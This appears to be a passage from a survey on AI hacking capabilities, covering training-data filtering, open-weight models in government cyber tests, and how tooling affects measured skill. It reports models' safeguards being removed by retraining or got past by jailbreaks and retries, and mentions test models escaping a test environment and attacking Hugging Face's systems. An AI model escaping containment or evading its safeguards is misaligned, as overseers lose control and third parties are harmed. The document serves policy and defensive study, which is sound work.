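Because further training can reverse unlearning, some researchers turned to filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training collection. The researchers discarded every flagged document in the strictest version, and in another used a classifier to keep some of the harmless ones in the final stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

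The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, with no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text quickly undid one of these older safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

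The retraining was modest in absolute terms, though, taking about 17 hours on two specialised processors. An attacker who can do that much can probably do more. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the main obstacle would be getting good training text, since dangerous biological knowledge is scarce and takes expertise to compile.

The filtered models could still use the answer to a question when the researchers supplied a passage containing it. An additional safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and a supplied passage.

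Both weaknesses are probably worse in cybersecurity. Li and colleagues gathered their hacking texts by keyword search on GitHub, and note that once someone packages an exploit in a standard attack tool, much less skilled people can use it. An attacker would therefore have little trouble finding text for retraining. Supplying information during use is easier still, because an agent reads manuals, source code and error messages as part of its normal work. Google has already seen attackers do something similar by giving a model a collection of 85,000 vulnerability cases.

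A cyber agent can also run an exploit on a practice machine, see within seconds whether it worked, and try again, so it might fill gaps in its knowledge of hacking by experiment. Someone working with a biological virus needs a laboratory and often has to wait much longer for a result, so gaps in a model's knowledge of biology may leave its user stuck.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but poorly against general tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking combines precise facts with general programming skill, so their result applies to only part of it. Li and colleagues had earlier drawn a similar distinction: they considered their cyber questions useful for measuring risk but thought biology was better suited to unlearning. A model can lose knowledge of the history of biological weapons programmes without becoming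 much worse at medicine, whereas most cyber knowledge is useful for both attack and defence.

### Removing cybersecurity during training

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere published *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, an attempt to get the effect of several filtered models from one training run. They gave a model a large shared core and four small modules, one each for cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text on one of these subjects always updated the matching module but updated the core only some of the time, so much of the specialised knowledge ended up in the module. Switching off a module then removed much of what the model knew about that subject.

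A developer could switch on the cyber module for verified defenders and leave it off for everyone else, or delete it before publishing the weights. Training the modular model took about a fifth as much compute as training five separate filtered models. On average across the four subjects, it lost about as much of the targeted knowledge as they did and kept about as much of the rest. In the same experiment, further training mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method, but it restored less of the removed knowledge in the modular and filtered models. However, this retraining used only about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than in "Deep Ignorance".

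Modules had a clear advantage over filtering when the researchers labelled only half the training text by subject. They measured each model's remaining ability on the removed subjects by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in training. With its modules off, the modular model predicted text on those subjects as well as the ordinary model had after 60% of its training. The filtered model matched the ordinary model at 85%, because the filter had let through all the unlabelled text. The modules' advantage matters in practice because a developer could never perfectly label trillions of tokens. The modular model still kept a good deal of ability, though much of it may be general skill at predicting English.

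This experiment provides little evidence about hacking ability. The cyber text consisted of research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, much of it material a defender would want. The shared core kept 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary program code. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could find a vulnerability, and their largest model had only 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities that overlap substantially may be impossible to separate by any method.

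Two related studies used subjects that are easier to separate. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training that confined knowledge of biology to chosen parameters, which the researchers could then remove. This method used computing power less efficiently but did less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. In their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computing power. They found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and Roland and colleagues saw the same trend. If it holds for cyber facts in much larger models, filtering could become more useful. But larger models also reason better and may be able to work out more of the missing material.

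### Anthropic's experiment with Claude Opus 4.7

By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

Anthropic went slightly further in April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7 a week after announcing Mythos Preview. In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which presumably means reducing them more than its other abilities. The announcement gives no method or result. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as less advanced than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks but also less capable in general, so the comparison does not show whether the experiment worked.

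In addition to the experiment, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that block high-risk cyber requests. The model was still good enough at security work to power Claude Security. Fable 5, released less than two months later, also had classifiers that restricted the use of its cyber skills.

### Attack skill as a by-product of programming

Finding a vulnerability involves reading code, working out what it does and looking for a case its author didn't expect. Fixing an ordinary bug involves much the same work. AISI and Anthropic have suggested that hacking ability is a by-product of such general skills. If so, a developer could remove every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that can hack.

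*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues against filtering on the grounds that many attacks depend on reasoning about a particular system, including obscure systems that never appeared in the training data. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that nobody is known to have described before, so there was no document for a filter to remove.

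Of the 2,225 cyber questions in WMDP, 790 involve reviewing program code and another 300 involve interpreting network traffic. Roughly half the set therefore tests reading skills that programmers and network engineers also use every day. Removing those skills would make a model much less useful.

The argument is weaker for the 454 questions about breaking into a system and what to do afterwards, many of which concern well-known attack tools. A tool's commands, or the way a particular kind of malware hides from antivirus products, appear in relatively few documents, so a model could lack these facts and still write a good web page. Filtering would have achieved little against PROMPTSTEAL, because administrators use commands similar to the ones it requested. Filtering might do more against requests for specialised ways to evade security products, especially if the model has no internet connection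 and its user doesn't know what information to supply.

An experienced attacker could supply the missing facts by pasting a description of the technique into the prompt. Removing separable facts would therefore mainly hinder novices, as refusals and account checks probably do. The advantage of removing them is that a jailbreak cannot reveal facts the model never learned.

But defenders need many of these facts too. A malware analyst's model may fail to recognise a technique that was filtered out of its training data, and a filter, unlike a classifier, cannot make an exception for the analyst. The developer would have to train a second model, add a removable module or, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, let trusted users' models search a restricted database. With each option, someone would again have to vet defenders before giving them access, even though the public model would need no such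 vetting.

### Training attackers in order to defend

Zhuo and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite: defenders should train AI agents to hack, because attackers are expected to have such agents whatever responsible developers do. They argue that skilled labour used to be expensive, so attackers either concentrated on valuable targets or used crude automated tools on everyone else. An agent can tailor an attack to each small target at little extra cost, and it can fail most of the time and still make money. In a hypothetical case where each attempt costs $1 and one in 1,000 succeeds, earning $5,000, the attacker makes a profit of $4,000 per 1,000 attempts.

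Some argue that developers' safeguards cannot prevent AI-enabled malware because attackers can turn to open-weight models. Defenders therefore need to know which weaknesses an automated attacker would find and exploit first. Ordinary tools for detecting vulnerabilities list many possible flaws but are poor at predicting how an attacker would use them.

Under the proposal, researchers would first build tests that cover the whole course of an attack, including steps that existing tests omit, such as combining several exploits. They would then train agents in cyber ranges, where a computer can check whether an exploit worked and reward the agent if it did. The strongest agents would remain in isolated copies of real systems, with strict limits on their tools and a tamper-evident record of every action. The people in charge of the agents would assign each version to a release tier based on its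 measured skill.

Only the defensive results would leave the range. When an offensive agent finds a way in, the record of its attack could yield a suggested patch and a test that checks whether the flaw has returned. Researchers could also use these records to train separate agents that detect attacks, trace their causes and repair the software, and could then release those agents to the public.

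Zhuo and colleagues also consider the objections that good records of real attacks are hard to obtain and that current agents handle specialised security tools poorly. Attackers might also find AI too unreliable to use widely, or AI progress might slow. The researchers reply that imperfect tools still spread when they reduce costs, and that defenders should not plan on progress stopping. The intrusions since February 2026 support both replies. Developers have also begun to train models specifically for offensive work, though OpenAI gives GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved organisations instead of confining it to an audited range.

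Relying on containment is harder to justify. The incident at Hugging Face showed that models can escape from a test environment. An agent trained to break into networks is especially dangerous to keep in an isolated network, and the better the training works, the stronger the isolation must be. The agent's weights would also be valuable to a thief. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that limiting these skills to responsible users is a major challenge, and suggest strict access controls as one possible answer.

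Their plan to release purely defensive agents also conflicts somewhat with their case against filtering. If attack skill comes largely from general programming and reasoning, an agent that can find and fix the cause of a vulnerability probably has much of the skill needed to exploit it. A provider can limit such an agent to repairs while it runs on the provider's own servers, as Anthropic does with Claude Security. If the provider released the weights, anyone could retrain the agent or connect it to other tools. Sharing the agent's patches and tests would be safer than releasing the agent itself.

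## Kimi K3 and other models anyone can download

Restrictions on a closed model lose much of their value once an open-weight model can do the same work. Between June and November 2026, two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, published the weights of several models with rapidly improving hacking skills. Moonshot released one of them, Kimi K3, through hosted services on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government testers, AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment.

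### The joint test of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model scores points for each milestone towards a full exploit. Crashing the program is an early milestone, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", is AISI's simulated company network. The table includes more precise ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

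| Test | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was better at attacking a network than at writing browser exploits. It completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. AISI had reached a similar conclusion in April about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic then offered to only about 50 organisations.

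The testers had switched off the American models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table does not show how much an ordinary user could get those models to do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks. An attacker without a good jailbreak might already have found it more useful in July than a stronger American model that blocked the work.

The assessment was preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating was based on ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings. Moonshot had not yet published the weights when the results came out, so the testers probably used a hosted copy, and its host could have put a classifier in front of it.

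### Why publication is irreversible

When Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign, it could read the group's requests, close the group's accounts and improve its own classifiers. Moonshot could do none of this against a group running its own copy of Kimi K3, because the requests would never reach Moonshot and the group would have no account to close. If researchers later found a dangerous skill in the model, Moonshot could publish a safer version, but attackers could keep using the old one.

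Refusal training stays with the published weights, but people who have the weights can undo it. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. That helps a company that builds a product on the model and does not want customers to manipulate it, but it does little to stop an attacker. CAISI points out that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks.

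Attackers may not need to modify the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the same test on it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got past this by trying again.

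Anthropic's researchers obtained similar results with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so the comparison with Claude should be treated with some caution, but government testers had also found the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2 weak.

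Safeguards on closed models also fail. Researchers at Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web. But Google and xAI can fix their models for every user at once.

The size of the strongest open-weight models limits who can run them privately. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would need about 2.8 terabytes of memory, almost 90 times as much as a home computer with 32 gigabytes. Most people therefore use such models through a hosting company, which can monitor requests and close accounts, as Hugging Face could with malware like PROMPTSTEAL. A state or a rich criminal group, however, can buy or rent its own machines.

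Smaller models weaken this limit. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai has also published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. A programmer's blog post, *A year to fix security*, argues that almost anyone with some savings could run that model day and night, and that it needs hardly any human help to carry out attacks. It would probably need more help than that against well-defended targets, but many targets are poorly defended.

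### Precautions before release

A developer cannot control a model after publishing it, so it has to take any precautions beforehand. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. On 14 August, Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Only selected security partners would have access during that time.

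This delay was a much shorter version of what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In the spring, serious bugs in open-source software took two weeks on average to patch after Anthropic reported them, so Z.ai's partners could have fixed only a few urgent problems. Results that Fasano and colleagues published a month after the delay ended suggest that the time spent strengthening safeguards did not achieve much either.

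Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 24 October, less skilled at hacking. The model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows initial training on text. Maier explains that Moonshot had noticed hacking ability rising steadily as this training expanded. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

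Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of these exploitation tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

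This comparison, of a kind developers rarely publish, supports the view that hacking skill comes largely from general programming skill. The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but an attacker could still expect the model to solve about four out of five tasks. Maier says the released model remained substantially better at exploits than Kimi K3. More filtering might have reduced the skill further, but it would probably also have made the model worse at programming.

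Moonshot also stated a principle that future open-weight releases should not extend the frontier of cyber capability. It said that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If all open-weight developers followed such a rule, defenders would always have some time to prepare. However, Moonshot judged its own compliance using an internal test that outsiders could not check.

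### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an outside evaluation published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than earlier ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first range, "Doing Life", as a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine has antivirus software, and the network rejects weaker login methods.

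Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the "Doing Life" range in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the same range, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the third range, "Zero Energy", which two of OpenAI's newest models had solved. With so few attempts, a difference of one success could easily be chance, so the results do not show that either model is better.

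The testers had disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of their tasks. The ranges had no active human defenders, and AISI again cautioned that success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services on 24 October, four and a half months later. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026), Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, and it released them that month, about five months after Mythos 5. An attacker willing to use the hosted model could have started sooner, since it did not refuse AISI's tasks.

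Defenders were not equally equipped to use the five months to prepare. Members of Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview since April or earlier, so they had at least seven months with a model that may have been nearly as capable. But under the US order, American members lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks in June, and foreign members lost it for longer. People without access to any Mythos model had to prepare with weaker or more restricted ones.

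### Measurements of the lag

Researchers measure the lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight model and counting the months between their releases.

| Researchers | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
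| AISI, July 2026, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Frontier of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

AISI's July estimate of four to seven months combined results from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as analysing a compiled program. A model gets five attempts at each task. The second is a set of cyber ranges, which require a model to plan and carry out a long attack. On one range, "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep working on a long task. DeepSeek V4-Pro did well on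 the short tasks but got less far on "The Last Ones" than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

The lag also depends on which hacking skill is tested. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% of Mythos 5, a model only two months older. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. By these figures, Z.ai had caught up at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. Defenders need to find flaws more than they need to exploit them, so a model with this profile may help them somewhat more than one equally good at both.

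The research group Epoch AI combines results into a cyber index. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on this index, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. They published on 16 October, eight days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag grows whenever a better closed model appears and shrinks when a better open-weight one does, so it can be longer just before a major open release than just after, even if the long-term pace has not changed.

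The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports another estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, 5.7 months, from Lyptus Research. Lyptus rates models by the length of hacking task they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. It found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Because the lag equals the doubling time, the best open-weight models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can. If both figures stay the same, the ratio will not change, but the tasks that anyone can automate with a downloaded model will keep getting longer.

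AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so the lag has shortened since then. In July, AISI did not know whether open-weight developers could reproduce the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The December test suggests that at least one of them could, and in about the usual time. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same while the skill available to everyone had risen.

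The evidence is mixed on whether open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months in general ability, which is shorter than its figure for cyber skill. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The model resembled GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in general ability, and Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cyber skill.

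Copying may help downloadable models catch up faster. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain Kimi K3's weak exploit scores, because Anthropic's classifiers would have kept most advanced attack work out of the copied material.

### The cost of an attack

Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. In July, AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, so this comparison overstates its price advantage. But it was still cheaper when AISI counted only tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 solved every time, at $0.28 per task compared with $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone who runs a private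 copy pays for computers and electricity instead.

Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in the December test cost about $42. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. If the failed attempts on "Doing Life" cost as much as the successful ones, each break-in cost about $140 on average. A ransomware group could afford that for almost any victim. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had already reported in June, when discussing the weaker GLM-5.2, that security researchers feared advanced hacking was becoming dramatically cheaper.

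Computing is only part of the cost of an attack, however. The tests on "The Last Ones" began with a foothold inside the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Attackers also need servers that are hard to trace and a way to turn stolen data into money.

### Whether to publish the weights

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", The Next Web reports. Papadatos argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Fasano and colleagues object mainly to Z.ai's weak safeguards, which they believe significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious users. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its open-weight competitors had to limit what they release, but Papadatos's argument does not depend on that.

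Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagrees. When OpenAI's test models attacked Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself. Delangue argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more, a claim Papadatos calls overstated. The case shows that an open-weight model can be useful in a real emergency, but Hugging Face is an AI company with unusually skilled staff, and a hospital could not easily have done the same.

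Open models have other benefits that do not depend on defenders acting faster than attackers. An analyst with a private copy can examine a client's confidential files without sending them to a provider. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires access to model weights. Moonshot also argues that open models help people audit old software that rarely gets a security review.

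Open weights matter most to defenders poorly served by verified-access programmes. A malware analyst working alone can download GLM-5.3 without submitting a passport, describing past work or waiting for approval, and no American official can cut off access to the downloaded copy. Limits on open-weight releases would therefore be easier to justify if closed providers approved small and foreign defenders more readily. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their own systems.

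Limits achieve little if only one developer adopts them. Z.ai and Moonshot released four increasingly capable models between June and October. If either company had withheld one of them, attackers would probably have had to wait only weeks or a few months for another. A common rule would delay attackers longer, but competing companies and governments would have to agree to it.

### Using the lag to prepare

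A third group, which includes AISI, focuses on using the time before open-weight models catch up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027, according to Martin. It has encouraged organisations to bring their basic security up to standard and to use AI to defend themselves.

Basic security may not be enough. "Doing Life" tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on a network that followed such guidance, and the model still broke through in three of ten attempts. The other seven failed even though nobody was watching the network, and a human defender might have noticed some of the three that succeeded. Basic measures therefore seem to make an attack less likely to succeed and to give defenders more chances to detect it.

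*A year to fix security* credits Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak with doing a lot of good before comparable models became public. But volunteers and small companies have been slow to repair the flaws these programmes found, which leaves the remaining flaws open to attackers who use downloaded models. Even a published fix can help attackers until it reaches users. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

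The lag also limits how long restricting a closed model makes sense. Once an open-weight model is equally skilled, blocking a request does little to stop a capable attacker but still hinders honest users. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks follows the same reasoning. If Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Mythos 5 at most kinds of hacking, Anthropic has less reason to keep Mythos 5 from ordinary defenders. Three cyber ranges are not enough to establish that the two are equal, particularly for exploits, where earlier open-weight models were furthest behind. Even if they are, the restrictions would still hinder novice attackers who cannot run a large model themselves.

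### Government policy on open weights

China's president, Xi Jinping, has endorsed open-weight AI while stressing "human control" over AI, The Next Web reports. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford University, says the country's AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse for hacking or biology. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June without publishing a safety framework, and did not reply when TechCrunch asked about the model. Two months later Z.ai was delaying GLM-5.3 for safety tests, and by October Moonshot was publishing measurements of the skill it had removed. Both companies seem to have taken these steps voluntarily.

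The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly does not cover open-weight ones. A review before release could matter more for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot fix or withdraw it afterwards. But an American review would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot, whose models attackers in any country can download.

Some developers are instead trying to add protection around open models. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A hosting company could use such a classifier to block malicious requests to its hosted copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that defenders can run on their own computers to search code for vulnerabilities. Neither tool restricts an attacker with a private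 copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the attacker can't exploit flaws that defenders have already found with Antares and fixed.

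## An experiment with a small model and hand-built tooling

Withholding a model works best if most of an attacker's capability comes from the model itself. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that capability belongs to the whole system, including the tooling around the model, and that the measured result also depends on how testers score it. They conclude that restricting models is necessary but not sufficient. Their evidence comes from two experiments, one on finding vulnerabilities and one on counting jailbreaks.

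### Nine planted flaws

The researchers wrote a test program of about 550 lines and planted nine vulnerabilities in it, each of a different type. Most were memory-handling errors, and one was a set of login details written into the code. The researchers also included safe uses of functions that often cause problems, to mislead tools that only search for suspicious words.

The model, Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, has 1.2 billion parameters, less than a two-thousandth as many as Kimi K3. In the first configuration, it worked inside tooling the researchers had built by hand. Seven agents with different roles examined the source code, helped by one program that searched for known dangerous patterns and another that corrected the labels on suspected flaws. The system then ran the test program on many unusual inputs, a technique called fuzzing, while a checker detected memory errors. The researchers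 had written the starting inputs, and the model produced variations on them. This system found all nine vulnerabilities in about four minutes on an ordinary laptop.

The second configuration used the same model and test program, but without the pattern search, the handwritten inputs or the label correction. The model had to find vulnerable lines and write inputs to crash the program itself. It confirmed none of the nine flaws with a crash, and some of its inputs were placeholder text or pieces of commands. It flagged six suspicious lines, two of which contained planted flaws, and identified the type of flaw correctly for only one.

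### What the difference isolates

The model and the test program stayed the same, so the difference between nine discoveries and zero (or two) comes from the hand-built parts and from the scoring, which in the second configuration credited only the model's own work. Riegler and colleagues traced each discovery to the component that made it. They attributed seven of the nine to the pattern search and the handwritten inputs, and credited the model with one, the login details, which a simple text search had also found. The tooling would therefore probably have found all nine without a language model.

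Reporting that the 1.2-billion-parameter model found nine flaws out of nine would credit it with work done by conventional security tools. The result is a useful warning about measurement, but much weaker evidence that an attacker can replace a restricted model with a small one and good tooling. Attackers had tools for pattern searching and fuzzing long before language models existed, and Mythos Preview caused concern because it found flaws that such tools had missed.

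The researchers had also tuned the tooling to this one program. They developed it over five versions against the same nine flaws, and it found the last flaw only after they added a search for that kind of error. One early version scored 100% because it was reading the answers from comments in the test code, a mistake the researchers found and corrected.

They accept that the score of nine is weak evidence of how the model would do on other software, and rest their argument on the gap between the two configurations. They say that no amount of tuning helps the model without the tooling. But tuning raises the score with the tooling, so the gap could be much smaller on an unfamiliar program. The lower score is also uncertain, since repeated runs of the same configuration pointed to between zero and four of the planted flaws.

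### Larger models with the same tooling

Riegler and colleagues did not try a larger model, so their experiment cannot show whether one would have found the flaws unaided. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues came close to running that test in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026). They gave several open-weight models the same simple tooling and descriptions of ten known vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the model had to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. Every model ran on a single graphics card.

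On the four hardest tasks, models with 4 and 9 billion parameters failed in all 12 runs. A 27-billion-parameter model of the same generation succeeded once, and the newest model of that size succeeded up to eight times. With the same tooling, the choice of model therefore made a large difference, and two generations of progress helped more than a larger size did.

In almost every run the researchers examined, including the failed ones, the model identified the right part of the program. The harder step was building an input that triggered the flaw. In one run, a model submitted 243 files that all began with the same wrong byte, so the program rejected them before reaching the vulnerable code. A newer model made the same mistake, but noticed it and succeeded on its 28th attempt. A simple tool that checked the file format would presumably have helped the older model as much as noticing the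 mistake helped the newer one, so better tooling can sometimes make up for a weaker model.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) shows more clearly how much tooling can make up for a weaker model. Four models searched a real program whose vulnerabilities were not public at the time. They worked first with a minimal prompt, then with detailed instructions, and then with those instructions plus a map of how the program's functions connect. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs.

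| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (small, open-weight) | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 (mid-range, open-weight) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 (strong, low-cost) | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (frontier) | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

Instructions alone more than doubled the number GLM-5.1 found but raised GPT-5.5's total by only 8%. The map almost doubled Gemma's total, but Gemma still found less than a third as many as GPT-5.5 did with the minimal prompt. The map lowered the totals of the other three models, so more tooling was not always better. With only two runs of each, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

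The newest small models need less help. In a wider comparison using the detailed instructions, Qwen 3.8 found 96 vulnerabilities on average, more than GPT-5.5. Qwen 3.8 is the 27-billion-parameter model that had done best in the crash tests, and an attacker could run it on one expensive graphics card. The comparison tested only the ability to find flaws, so it provides little evidence about whether Qwen could exploit them.

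Tooling can matter for frontier models as well. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program called AgentFlow that designs tooling automatically, reports that changing only the tooling could move one model's score several-fold. Riegler and colleagues put the range at roughly fourfold. Other comparisons have found much smaller effects. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored between 55.4% and 65.3% with five different sets of tooling. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of at most eight percentage points for two other models, although the amount of text they processed per solved task varied up to 40-fold. These studies compared established general-purpose tools, which may differ less than tooling built for one kind of task. They support the view that capability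 depends on both the model and the tooling, but a fourfold effect is probably not typical.

### What a jailbreak rate measures

In the other experiment, Riegler and colleagues used a group of small models to generate 225 jailbreak attempts against each of two larger models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Another AI model judged whether each attempt succeeded. A person then read the answers the judge counted as successes and kept only those with harmful content that someone could act on.

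| Share of the 225 attempts | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
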